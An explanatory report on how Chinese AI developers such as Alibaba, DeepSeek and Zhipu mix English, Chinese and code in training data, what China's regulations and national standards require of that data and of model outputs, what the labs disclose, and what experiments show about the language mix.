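# Why Chinese AI Developers Train on English and Multilingual Data, and How They Handle Values

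## How training data shapes a model's abilities and values

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek train these models on large amounts of English, other foreign-language text and computer code alongside Chinese. Chinese rules require anyone who offers such a model to the public in mainland China to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, democracy, patriotism and the rule of law. Foreign text might give a model foreign values, so a cautious developer might be expected to exclude it. How much this training conflicts with the rules depends on how the text affects the model and what the rules require in practice.

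### From raw text to an answer

A developer first gathers a training corpus, which is all the text the model will learn from. The data mix is the proportion of each language and type of text in the corpus, such as English, Chinese and code. Software then splits the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and predicts. A token is usually a word, part of a word or a character.

Pre-training is the first and by far the largest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the penalty is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and becomes large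 as *p* approaches 0.

People's values differ on questions such as "Should I turn down a job abroad to stay near my ageing parents?" As a hypothetical example, a corpus might contain many passages that raise this question, with 70% going on to encourage leaving and 30% staying. If the model gives probability *q* to the first continuation, its average penalty is −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *q* is 0.7. Pre-training therefore pulls the model towards the proportions in its text, whatever they are.

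Pretraining produces a base model, which is poorly suited to giving advice. Given the question about the parents, it may add a second question or continue with the life story of an imaginary forum user, because such text often follows similar questions on web pages. Developers then use post-training to make it answer questions.

Post-training usually starts with example answers. People or other models write good replies to many thousands of questions, and the developer continues next-token training on these replies. The model then answers the question about the parents in the style of the examples. If the examples emphasize duty to one's family, the model's answers will tend to as well.

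The next step is often reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes several answers to the same question, and human annotators say which they prefer. They might prefer answer A, which asks about the parents' health, to answer B, which says to follow one's dreams. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r* so that 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)) matches how often people choose A over B. The developer then adjusts the language model towards answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier version. Whoever writes the annotators' instructions directly influences what the model treats as a good answer.

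### The worry about imported values

The case for concern is that text carries judgements as well as facts, such as what counts as a good reason, whose side an advice column takes, and which events a history book puts first. If most of a corpus is English, and people in English-speaking countries wrote much of it, then judgements common in those countries will also be common in the corpus, and pre-training rewards the model for reproducing them. This can happen without anyone intending it, and filtering will not catch it, since each passage may be harmless by itself and the slant comes from how many passages share a judgement. Post-training can correct the model on questions the developer anticipated, but on other questions the model may fall back on the leanings it acquired in pre-training.

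This is a serious argument, but it is missing a step. A model predicts text from its context, which includes the language of the question. In the training data, a question in Chinese is mostly followed by Chinese text. A model that imitated this data perfectly would therefore answer a Chinese question as Chinese writers do, even if only a small part of the data were in Chinese. English text could change those answers only through cross-lingual transfer, the use in one language of knowledge or skills learned from text in another. Developers can hardly dismiss this possibility, because transfer is one of their main reasons for training on English text. Only experiments can show whether attitudes, such as those towards one's parents, transfer between languages as readily as algebra does.

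English text also doesn't necessarily reflect values common in English-speaking countries. Indian newspapers and Chinese physicists publish in English. Subject matter varies too. A relationship forum contains a great deal about ageing parents and a programming manual contains nothing, so two corpora with the same share of English could reflect quite different values.

### How much of the web is Chinese

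The open web has more English text than Chinese, though how much more depends heavily on what one counts. In W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), English accounts for 49.5% of websites on 15 August 2026, about 38 times the share of Chinese, which at 1.3% is below Polish and Turkish.

The gap is smaller in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers start from. *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (Cowhig, 2026) puts the archive's latest snapshot at roughly 42% English and 4.2% Chinese, a ratio of ten to one. These figures come from a ChatGPT answer reproduced in the blog post, so they indicate little more than the order of magnitude. By contrast, *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, reports that about 20% of all web pages are in English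 and about 19% are in Chinese.

Part of the disagreement comes from counting different units. W3Techs counts websites whose content language it knows, so a shop with ten pages counts as much as an encyclopedia with ten million. Common Crawl counts pages by the main language its software detects on each. The choice of sites matters at least as much. When OBDILCI looks only at the million most visited sites, the Chinese share drops from 19% to 2.77%, while the English share hardly changes. OBDILCI attributes this to a bias towards the large European languages, both in traffic and in the rankings used to measure it. Crawlers also can't access much Chinese writing. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, points out that WeChat and Douyin, two of the country's biggest platforms, do not share their data with outside developers.

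So the often-repeated 1.3% figure understates how much Chinese text exists. It better reflects how much a developer can collect freely, though page counts are more accurate even for that.

These figures describe web crawls, not the data mix of any model. Common Crawl acknowledges that English is overrepresented in its archive, and it lists filtered datasets that others have made from it, such as Google's C4 and Hugging Face's FineWeb. A developer may throw away most of a crawl, repeat the parts it likes, and add books, journals, code and machine-written text that no crawl contains. The figures also count pages rather than tokens, and a Chinese page can hold much more or much less text than an English one. Cowhig concludes only that the raw web favours English unless the developer deliberately compensates. Only the developers can say what they did about this, and their disclosures are patchy.

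### What the 2023 regulation requires

The main regulation is the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued jointly with six other government bodies and which took effect on 15 August 2023. AGORA provides an English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Measures cover services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such services to the public there.

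Article 4 requires providers to uphold the core socialist values. It forbids them to generate content that incites subversion of the state or overthrow of the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or promotes separatism, terrorism or ethnic hatred. It also bans obscenity and false and harmful information. Providers must respect social morality and ethics, and guard against discrimination, including by nationality or belief, when they select training data.

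Article 7 requires providers to use training data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and personal information, and take effective steps to improve the data's "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". It has no clause on language or foreign text. Article 19 lets officials require a provider to explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, so the state can learn about data mixes that the companies keep from everyone else.

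Services able to sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. Forty-eight new services completed this procedure in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

### What the national standards add

The details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The Chinese text is *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). "GB/T" marks the standard as recommended, but its introduction describes it as support for the filing process, so a company that wants to launch a service has good reason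 to follow it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Baidu and Huawei's cloud company helped draft it.

SAMR's service standard requires a provider that needs training data from abroad to combine domestic and foreign sources "reasonably". A companion standard on training data, SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), requires any training batch with foreign data to also contain a reasonable proportion of domestic data. Neither standard gives a figure, and neither do the service standard's instructions for assessors. A provider passes if its records show either no foreign data or a reasonable ratio of domestic to foreign data within the batch.

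The standard therefore permits foreign text and sets no numerical cap on it. CSET's translator explains that the Chinese word rendered as "foreign" means from outside the mainland, so it covers Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The clause classifies data by origin rather than language, so a Chinese-language newspaper from Taipei is foreign data and an English-language daily from Beijing is domestic. Elsewhere, the standard mentions English only as an example of a language for which the provider should have several sources. The clause is vague enough that officials could press for more domestic data without amending it.

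The binding limits concern content. Before collecting from a source, which may be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset, the provider must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the provider may not collect from that source. This category covers 29 kinds of risk, from subversion and harm to the national image to discrimination and breaches of privacy. After collecting, the provider must repeat the check and filter all the remaining data. Assessors then have people read at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96% must be free of such information. They also run automatic checks on at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of the data checked must pass.

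This will probably affect some foreign text much more than others. A site of programming questions would pass easily, but a foreign newspaper that often criticises the Chinese government might have its whole domain excluded, including harmless pages such as recipes. In its introduction to *Safety Specifications*, its translation of a draft of the companion standard, CSET notes that "safety" there includes censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light. Foreign-language text also takes more work to clear, because SAMR's data standard requires providers to assess each language and build separate keyword lists and classifiers for it.

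It is uncertain how strictly these rules are enforced. CSET doubts that the more demanding parts are enforceable when Chinese developers are competing so fiercely. The rules may also change. MLex's *China to refine data rules for AI model training under new plan* (2026) reports that the National Data Administration intends to refine those on training data.

### How the standards test for values

The finished model must also pass a test. The provider assembles at least 2,000 questions covering every language that the service supports, and assessors try at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be free of 31 listed risks, which are the 29 above plus two on accuracy and usefulness in sensitive fields. The model must decline at least 95% of the questions that it should decline, but it can't pass by refusing everything, because it may decline no more than 5% of a second set that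 it should answer. That second set must include questions about China's political system, beliefs, culture and history.

In this test, violating the core socialist values means producing one of eight kinds of banned content, nearly the same list as in Article 4. For the question about the ageing parents, "take the job" and "stay at home" both pass, and so would a model that recommended leaving every time. Such a case might fall under the Measures' clause on social morality or the service standard's clause asking that answers agree better with "mainstream perception", but the standard sets no pass mark for either. The test that Chinese developers have to pass therefore largely fails to detect the slow tilt that critics of English-heavy corpora fear.

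SAMR's companion standard on data defines pre-training as the stage that gives a model general knowledge. For fine-tuning, its term for post-training, it requires alignment data to fit "human values or ethics", without mentioning Chinese values. It also recommends checking prompts, annotated examples and text copied from other models against the same criterion. The chapter on pre-training data has no matching clause and instead requires developers to remove the banned content.

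## What the laboratories disclose about their training data

Chinese laboratories usually publish how many tokens they trained a model on, but the largest ones hardly ever break that total down into English, Chinese and code. As a result, nobody outside the companies, except perhaps the regulators, knows how much English the best-known Chinese models were trained on. The technical reports for new models still include a good deal about where the text came from and how the developers chose it.

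### Alibaba's Qwen models

Alibaba's Qwen series best shows how disclosure has changed over time. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes training the first models on up to 3 trillion tokens of web pages, encyclopedias, books and code, but on languages it states only that "a significant portion" of the data was in English and Chinese. That description would fit a corpus that was mostly English or one that was mostly Chinese.

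For the next generation, Alibaba enlarged the corpus to 7 trillion tokens in about 30 languages. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) names eleven of them. The team also had a 12-trillion-token dataset but used it only for the smallest model. It preferred the smaller, cleaner set for the larger models because it suspected that more text would not necessarily help.

The training corpus grew to 18 trillion tokens with Qwen2.5, and its subject matter changed. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2025), the developers used Qwen2 models to sort text by subject. They concluded that e-commerce, social media and entertainment take up too much of the web, often with repetitive or machine-generated pages, so they cut these subjects back and gave more weight to technology, science and academic research. This shift could affect the model's values even if the language shares stayed the same.

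*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a corpus of 36 trillion tokens, twice the size of Qwen2.5's. It covers 119 languages and dialects, up from 29 languages in Qwen2.5. The number of languages doesn't show how much of the text is in each one, because a language with a tiny amount of text counts as much as English. A language's share can also fall while its amount of text rises. If Chinese had made up 30% of the 2023 corpus and 10% of the 2025 one (both percentages are invented), the amount of Chinese text would still have quadrupled, from 0.9 trillion to 3.6 trillion tokens.

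### How Qwen3 found more text

Much of the new text came from documents that web crawlers handle badly. Alibaba used Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can read images, to extract text from a large collection of PDF-like documents, and then used Qwen2.5 to clean up the results. This produced trillions of additional tokens. Alibaba also used Qwen2.5 and its mathematics and coding versions to generate trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code.

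Machine-written text makes it harder to say which training data is foreign. If a Chinese company's model writes a textbook in English, the immediate source is Chinese, but the model learned to write it partly from foreign authors. Machine-written data could also include the effects of an earlier model's post-training, since Alibaba generated some of Qwen2.5's pre-training data with Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a model that had already been through post-training.

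To choose its training data, Alibaba labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, field, safety and other properties. It then ran ablations, training small models on different data mixes to compare the results. Alibaba has published this method but not the proportions that worked best.

Qwen3's pre-training had three stages:

- The first used over 30 trillion tokens of general text in all 119 languages.
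- The second used about 5 trillion higher-quality tokens, with a larger proportion of science, engineering, mathematics, code, reasoning tasks and machine-written text.
- The third used hundreds of billions of tokens, mostly from long documents, to teach the model to handle longer inputs.

The second stage accounts for about a seventh of the total. Alibaba does not give the share of science or code before or after the increase.

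### A vocabulary that began at OpenAI

Bai and colleagues built Qwen's vocabulary, the fixed list of strings that the model can treat as single tokens, from cl100k_base, a vocabulary that OpenAI had released publicly. They added common Chinese characters and words, as well as words from other languages. The resulting vocabulary has about 152,000 entries, and Qwen3 still uses one of almost exactly that size.

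Developers usually build such a list by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. A sample with little Chinese therefore produces many whole English words but breaks Chinese into small fragments, which makes Chinese slower and more expensive to process. Alibaba's additions address this problem. Borrowing the list did not give Alibaba any of OpenAI's training text, and the list itself contains no opinions.

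A language's share of a corpus's tokens depends partly on the vocabulary used to split the text. Suppose that Chinese makes up 25% of the tokens. If another vocabulary needed twice as many tokens for the Chinese text and the same number for the rest, Chinese would make up 40% of the same corpus. Two laboratories' percentages are therefore only roughly comparable, since their vocabularies can differ considerably. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Baichuan 2*, built a vocabulary for the Chinese company Baichuan that, in their comparison, compressed text to less than half the length that the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 did.

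### Smaller laboratories

Yang and colleagues presented Baichuan 2 partly as a response to open models that focused on English, such as Meta's first LLaMA. They trained it on 2.6 trillion tokens from web pages, books, research papers and code. They included a chart of the data by category but did not give the share of each language.

The start-up 01.AI trained its Yi models on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. *Yi* (2024) reports that the company started with Common Crawl and found a higher proportion of pornography and gambling among the Chinese pages than among the others. Simple filters missed much of it, so the company trained additional ones. Such filtering may leave an even smaller share of Chinese than the raw crawl has, unless the developer adds Chinese text from other sources.

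Wang, Jo and Mimno (2026), in *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?*, quote the Shanghai AI Laboratory's statement that Chinese and English web pages together make up 86.46% of InternLM2's training data. That leaves little room for other languages, but the corpus could be mostly English or mostly Chinese. The developers of YAYI 2 were more specific and put the Chinese share of their data at 41.5%. The developers of three other Chinese models, WeLM, Aquila2 and Tele-FLM, have also published ratios.

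### DeepSeek and Zhipu

DeepSeek has disclosed little about its training data. Wang and colleagues call the company "extremely terse" about the data for V3 and for R1, the reasoning model built on V3. They established that V3's corpus had 14.8 trillion tokens and "multilingual coverage beyond English and Chinese", but could not determine where the text came from.

DeepSeek disclosed somewhat more about its next generation of models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained the smaller of two models on 32 trillion tokens and the larger on 33 trillion. Mathematics and code remain "core components" of the data. The developers removed mass-produced and templated web pages, prioritized long documents such as scientific papers, and built a larger multilingual corpus to capture little-known facts "across different cultures". They do not disclose what share of the data each category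 makes up.

The larger multilingual corpus may have improved the model's knowledge in other languages. On MultiLoKo, a test of local knowledge in many languages, the smaller V4 base model scored 42.2, compared with 38.7 for the V3.2 base model, which has more than twice as many parameters. But DeepSeek also changed the model's design and the rest of its data, so the scores don't show how much the foreign-language text contributed.

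Zhipu, which developed GLM-5 with Tsinghua University, gives detailed figures for code but no breakdown by human language. *GLM-5* (2026) reports 28.5 trillion training tokens and a 28% increase in unique code tokens. The developers trained separate classifiers for less common programming languages such as Scala and Lua. They also collected about 10 million pairs of software problems and proposed fixes, which totaled about 160 billion unique tokens after filtering. They tried to exclude machine-written text from the mathematics and science data, whereas Alibaba had produced such text in bulk for Qwen3.

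Laboratories can publish a full breakdown of their training data, as *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) does for Solar Open, a Korean model. Although the developers set out to build a model centred on Korean, 13.0 trillion of its 19.7 trillion training tokens are general English and only 1.1 trillion are general Korean, a ratio of nearly twelve to one. This ratio may not hold for Chinese laboratories, which have far more text in their own language, but it shows that a model's national purpose is a poor guide to the languages in its training data.

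| Laboratory and model | Year of report | Tokens (trillions) | Languages | Code | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen | 2023 | Up to 3 | "A significant portion" English and Chinese | Included | Split between English and Chinese |
| Baichuan, Baichuan 2 | 2023 | 2.6 | Multilingual | Included | Language shares |
| 01.AI, Yi | 2024 | 3.1 | English and Chinese | Included | Split between the two, at least in the text |
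| Shanghai AI Laboratory, InternLM2 | 2024 | 4 for its successor, InternLM3 | Chinese and English web pages 86.46% together | – | Split between the two |
| DeepSeek, V3 | 2024 | 14.8 | "Beyond English and Chinese" | Included | Sources and language shares |
| Alibaba, Qwen2.5 | 2025 | 18 | Multilingual | Data from Qwen2.5-Coder added | Language and code shares |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 | 119 languages and dialects | Share raised in second stage | Language shares, size of the increase |
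| Zhipu, GLM-5 | 2026 | 28.5 | No shares | 28% more unique tokens | Language shares, total code share |
| DeepSeek, V4 | 2026 | 32 and 33 | Larger multilingual corpus | "Core" component | Language and code shares |
| Upstage (Korea), Solar Open | 2026 | 19.7 | 66% general English, 6% general Korean | 19%, including mathematics | Split between code and mathematics |

### Whether disclosure has shrunk

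Chinese developers probably disclose less about the languages in their training data than they once did. In 2023 and 2024, several published at least a partial breakdown by percentage. In 2026, DeepSeek and Zhipu described their filters in some detail but gave no share for any human language. Alibaba announced Qwen3.8 in August 2026 but had not posted a technical report for that family on the preprint server arXiv by November, according to a note in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026), a paper on inferring which tokens were in a model's pre-training data.

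The trend is less clear than it sounds. Most of the percentages came from smaller developers, and Alibaba did not give an English share even in 2023. Alibaba did become more open about its methods for a while, and its account of how it gathered and sorted text is fuller for Qwen3 than for the first Qwen.

### Testing the finished models

Outsiders can also look for signs of the data mix by testing which languages the models handle well. *How Chinese are Chinese Language Models?* (Wen-Yi, Jo and colleagues, 2024) compared six open Chinese models with Meta's Llama 3 and a model from the French company Mistral in 18 languages. Wang and colleagues, from the same Cornell University group, later extended the work to 21 language variants, with six Chinese and four Western models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

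One test uses 997 English sentences and their professional translations. For each sentence, Wang and colleagues add up the model's prediction penalties, the same −log *p* that pre-training reduces. They divide the total for the English text by the total for its translation and call this ratio information parity. If an English sentence has a total penalty of 60 and its Kazakh translation has 120, the parity is 0.5, so the model predicts the Kazakh much less well. Using totals keeps a language from scoring worse merely because the vocabulary splits it into more tokens. A second test has 900 multiple-choice questions about short passages, translated into each language.

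In Wen-Yi and colleagues' 2024 study, the Chinese models were slightly better at Mandarin and otherwise indistinguishable from the Western ones. Both groups did better in languages with more speakers, to nearly the same degree. The researchers also examined Chinese regulation and the developers' reports, and found no consistent policy for or against language diversity.

Wang and colleagues predicted how developers' priorities would affect their models' language abilities. Developers seeking mainly high scores on international benchmarks would produce models with the same strengths as Western ones. A focus on the domestic market might improve performance in Mandarin alone, or also in minority languages such as Tibetan and Uyghur. Developers targeting neighbouring countries would produce models that did better in Japanese, Korean or Vietnamese.

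The results are consistent with Chinese developers focusing on international benchmarks and Mandarin. Across languages, the average information parity of the Chinese models correlated with that of the Western models at about 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. For reading comprehension after post-training, the correlation was 0.99. Mandarin was the one clear exception, where the Chinese models did better. They had no advantage in minority languages. When asked to name the language of web texts from China, all the models did badly on Kazakh and most failed on Uyghur. Llama 3, an American model, was unusually good at Uyghur.

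These correlations are limited evidence about data mixes, because almost any model trained on web text will be good at French and bad at Tibetan, and that gap alone raises the correlation. A corpus that is 40% Chinese and one that is 5% Chinese could both produce the pattern. Another limitation is that the reading passages and test sentences were translated from English. The two DeepSeek models in the 2026 study were also adapted from Alibaba's and Meta's models, so their scores reveal little about DeepSeek's own pre-training corpus. Still, the Chinese models read French and German about as well as the Western ones, which would be surprising if Chinese developers had kept foreign-language text to a minimum.

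Wang and colleagues suspect that benchmarks explain much of the similarity. They point out that DeepSeek evaluated R1 on ten English benchmarks and only three Chinese ones. They also mention shared training data, which could produce the similarity even if no developer cared about benchmarks. They recommend interviews and a closer study of documents to find out what shapes developers' priorities.

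## Why developers say foreign-language text improves capability

Chinese developers give four main reasons for training on foreign-language text: English web pages are more plentiful and often better, knowledge learned in one language can be used in another, training on code and textbooks improves reasoning, and their products have users abroad. Most of these reasons get only a sentence or two in technical reports. *Large Language Model's Training Data White Paper* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), published by Alibaba's research institute, makes a fuller argument. A few developers have also published small experiments on the mix of languages in training data.

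### The quality of English web text

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the state-owned company China Telecom developed Tele-FLM, a model with 52 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). In *Tele-FLM Technical Report*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) explain that they used about twice as much English as Chinese because the English text was better, especially the web pages. They considered Common Crawl's good sources to be mostly English and its Chinese pages to be less informative. They report that a 2:1 ratio worked better than 1:1, but they give no scores for the comparison.

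The corpus's proportions fit this explanation. The web text has about twice as much English as Chinese, but the books are split almost evenly, and the question-and-answer data has twice as much Chinese as English. The developers apparently preferred English where they thought the Chinese text was poor.

The amount of available text also matters. Tele-FLM trained on 2 trillion tokens, so a 2:1 ratio leaves at most about 0.67 trillion for Chinese. A Chinese-only run of the same length would have to go through that text three times, unless the developers had more Chinese text or relaxed their filters. Li and colleagues do not say whether they had more. They did not treat repetition as harmful in itself, since they repeated the encyclopedias and classical Chinese works 2.5 times.

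It is less clear that Chinese web text is worse than English in general. Yu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus*, pooled several open Chinese datasets and used a model to rate each text's educational value from 0 to 5. Only 17.5% scored above 3, but they did not rate any English text the same way, so this does not show that English is better.

The choice of language mix also depends on the datasets a developer has. Tele-FLM used WuDaoCorpora, a Chinese collection that Yu and colleagues consider relatively coarse. BAAI's own Aquila2 models, described in *Aquila2 Technical Report* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), also used it. A company with better Chinese sources might reasonably choose a smaller share of English.

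### Facts, code and textbooks

Fu and colleagues argue that much of the world's knowledge is objective fact, which is the same in English and Chinese. A model could learn how a vaccine works from an English textbook and explain it in Chinese. They add that good enough machine translation can make up for some of the missing Chinese text.

Some indirect evidence suggests that models share skills between languages. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models for Zhipu and Tsinghua University on a corpus with four times as much English as Chinese. They tested the models on the same school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese translation. In both languages, the models started to improve when their loss, the average prediction penalty across the training text, fell to about 2.2. This is consistent with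 the models learning a single mathematical skill for both languages. But the researchers had no comparison model trained without English, so the Chinese fifth of the corpus might have been enough for the models to learn to solve the Chinese problems.

Fu and colleagues value code for reasoning because it is full of "if this, then that" conditions, and textbooks because they set out mathematical arguments step by step. They write that as models became able to handle longer inputs, developers moved from short programs to whole software projects, and from school textbooks to university ones. A ban on English would be awkward to apply to code, since most programming languages borrow their keywords from English.

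Developers did not always value code this highly. *WeLM* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), from WeChat's AI team, listed source code among the noise to filter out of its data. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues attributed Aquila2's better reasoning partly to a larger share of code and partly to the size of the models, but did not separate the two effects. On their collection of reasoning tests, the chat versions scored 49 with 7 billion parameters, 70 with 34 billion and 75 with 70 billion.

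### Users in other countries

Alibaba's report on Qwen3 gives a commercial reason for supporting 119 languages, which is to make the model accessible to people around the world. A company with that goal would want foreign-language text even if it did not improve the model's Chinese.

Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, emphasized this foreign audience in a January 2026 discussion on Chinese state television, which Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation* translates. He said developers around the world had built about 180,000 models from Qwen, and that Alibaba wanted to support Chinese companies wherever they operated. When the host asked what had made Qwen's results possible, he credited years of investment in models and cloud computing. He did not mention languages or the data mix, so the interview supports the commercial motive but not the claim that foreign-language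 text improves capability.

Foreign words are also useful inside China. Su and colleagues put common English, Japanese and Korean words in WeLM's vocabulary because these words are popular on the Chinese internet.

### Early experiments on the language mix

WeLM provides the most direct test of whether English helps a model with Chinese. The standard version had 10 billion parameters and trained on 13% English and 87% Chinese text. Su and colleagues then trained two more models of the same design, one with 1% English and one with 25%.

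On CLUE, a collection of Chinese language-understanding tests, the model trained on 13% English text did best, beating even the model trained on 99% Chinese and 1% English. On SuperGLUE, a similar collection in English, scores rose with the share of English.

The researchers also had the models translate English news into Chinese. The model with 1% English improved fastest at first but finished last. The one with 25% English also did worse than the standard version, and the researchers concluded that it had seen too little Chinese to write the language fluently.

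This result gives some support to including English, but the researchers think English helped because English words often appear in the Chinese tests. Knowing what "CEO" means will help a model read a Chinese business article, but this doesn't show that the model can learn chemistry from English books and use it in Chinese. The researchers also trained only one model on each mix, so chance may account for some of the difference.

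The 13% figure is also a poor guide for developers today. Performance on the translation test levelled off after about 200 billion tokens, and Su and colleagues thought a model of this size could absorb no more. Alibaba has since trained models of similar size on trillions of tokens, so even a small share of Chinese in their training data can amount to more text than WeLM's entire corpus.

Zhang and colleagues tried a wider range of mixes for Aquila2, using models with 1.3 billion parameters. Training loss was lower when the corpus had two or three English tokens for every Chinese one. Loss generally rose with the share of Chinese, and they suggested that Chinese might be harder to learn. They used these results and scores on practical tasks to set the mix for the full-size models.

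### Why loss is a weak measure of capability

Loss is a poor way to compare corpora with different mixes of languages, though it is easy to measure. Changing the mix also changes the text the model has to predict. Suppose a model has an average loss of 2.0 on English and 2.4 on Chinese (invented figures). Its loss is 2.2 on text with equal numbers of English and Chinese tokens, and 2.1 on text with three English tokens for every Chinese one, even though the model hasn't changed. This effect could explain part of Aquila2's results.

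Loss per token also depends on how the vocabulary splits the text. When Li and colleagues tested several models on Chinese web pages, Meta's Llama 2 had a lower loss per token than Tele-FLM (1.42 compared with 1.92), but it needed more than twice as many tokens for the same text. Llama 2 often breaks a Chinese character into several pieces, and the later pieces are easier to guess once it has seen the first. When the researchers divided the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, Tele-FLM did far better, at 0.64 bits per byte compared with 1.06 for Llama 2. A higher loss per token therefore does not show that Chinese is harder to learn than English, because a Chinese token may contain more information.

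Measuring loss per byte solves that problem, but it doesn't show how well a model answers questions. Tele-FLM predicted Chinese text better than Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B in all seven categories that Li and colleagues tested. But it scored 65 on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, while Qwen1.5-72B scored 84. One possible reason is that the text used to measure loss resembled Tele-FLM's training data. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues introduced a new batch of data while training Aquila2's 34-billion-parameter model, its loss fell sharply, but its scores on practical tasks did not immediately change.

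Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models of different sizes with the same corpus, vocabulary and basic design, and found that overall loss predicted their scores on 12 tests in English and Chinese. Changing the language mix changes the corpus, so overall loss may not be as good a guide. Researchers who compare language mixes therefore need to measure loss separately for each language and also test the models on tasks.

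### The 2025 experiments

In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL trained models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages, including Chinese. They varied the share of English in the training data from 0% to 100%.

They gave languages with less text more than their proportional share of the corpus. A language with *w* words in the source data gets a weight of *w*^(1/3.3), so a language with 1,000 times as much text as another gets only about eight times as much space.

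In one set of runs, the training data stayed at 100 billion tokens, so every additional English token replaced one in another language. The average loss on the other languages stayed fairly steady until English reached about 40% of the data, and then rose. Average scores on practical tests in those languages did not fall noticeably even when English made up half of the data or more.

The other set kept the non-English text at 90 billion tokens and added English until the total reached 225 billion. Even when English made up 60% of the text, performance in the other languages stayed about the same. This setup is closer to the position of a Chinese developer that has used all its good Chinese text and has computing power to spare. For such a developer, the results suggest that adding English does little or no harm.

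They do not show that English helps much, though. Adding as much as 135 billion tokens of English barely changed the average for the other languages. If much knowledge had transferred, one might expect some improvement. The models may have been too small to benefit, or the tests may have failed to detect any benefit.

A separate experiment supports transfer more strongly. The researchers trained models on a group of mostly Slavic languages and used English, Russian or both as the main additional language. Until the additional language reached half of the corpus, English was about as useful as Russian, which is closely related to most of the group. Using both gave the best results. The results suggest that a language can benefit from text in another language that isn't closely related, which matters for Chinese because it is unrelated to English.

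The researchers also tested whether training on many languages worsens performance in the main one, a question relevant to Qwen3, which covers 119 languages. They kept English at 40% of the corpus and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When each language had its natural share of the remaining text, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 other languages. When the researchers gave smaller languages more than their natural share, the loss on English rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707.

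Foroutan and colleagues found that introducing languages in stages did not help models trained from scratch. They compared three staged schedules with training on all languages from the start. The staged models learned at different rates but ended with about the same loss on the non-English languages. This counts against a claim in Fu and colleagues' white paper that a developer can partly make up for a shortage of text in a language by arranging the order in which the model learns its languages. The white paper's example is SeaLLM, which Alibaba's DAMO Academy built by training Meta's Llama 2 further, first on English, Chinese and the larger South-East Asian languages, and then on smaller ones such as Khmer and Lao. The order may still matter when a developer adapts a finished model in this way.

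These experiments are far more systematic than WeLM's or Aquila2's, but they too are small by current standards. Qwen3's corpus was 160 times as large as the corpus in the longest run. The main results are averages across languages, so the results for Chinese alone might be better or worse. The researchers did not study post-training.

### Whether Chinese text is in short supply

Fu and colleagues state that a shortage of Chinese text is not an important constraint on Chinese models. They acknowledge that there is a large gap between the amounts of English and Chinese text on the web, but write that quantity has not been decisive in practice. Later in the paper, they say that an inadequate supply of training data has to some extent held back China's efforts to catch up. In that passage they are discussing training data in general, and they argue that regulators should control what models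 produce and relax the rules on what goes into them. Alibaba would benefit from such a change, which is a reason to be cautious about the claim.

In 2026, Stan reported growing warnings from Chinese experts that a lack of high-quality Chinese text could limit the country's AI as much as American chip restrictions do. Closed platforms such as WeChat and Douyin contribute to the shortage, and publishers have begun to prohibit the use of their work for AI training. Yu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the scarcity of good Chinese datasets often limits Chinese models, although they were presenting their own datasets as a remedy.

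Chen (2026) takes a more optimistic view in *Why data may become China’s most durable advantage in the AI race*, describing Chinese-language data as a "more winnable" area for China while the United States restricts its access to technology. To increase the supply, China's National Data Administration plans to have validated training datasets by 2028 for fields such as manufacturing, energy, healthcare and finance. Jiang (2026), in *The world faces an AI data crunch*, connects this effort to the government's "AI Plus" strategy of building AI into the wider economy. These datasets should help specialised industrial products, but they are a poor substitute for the everyday writing on closed platforms.

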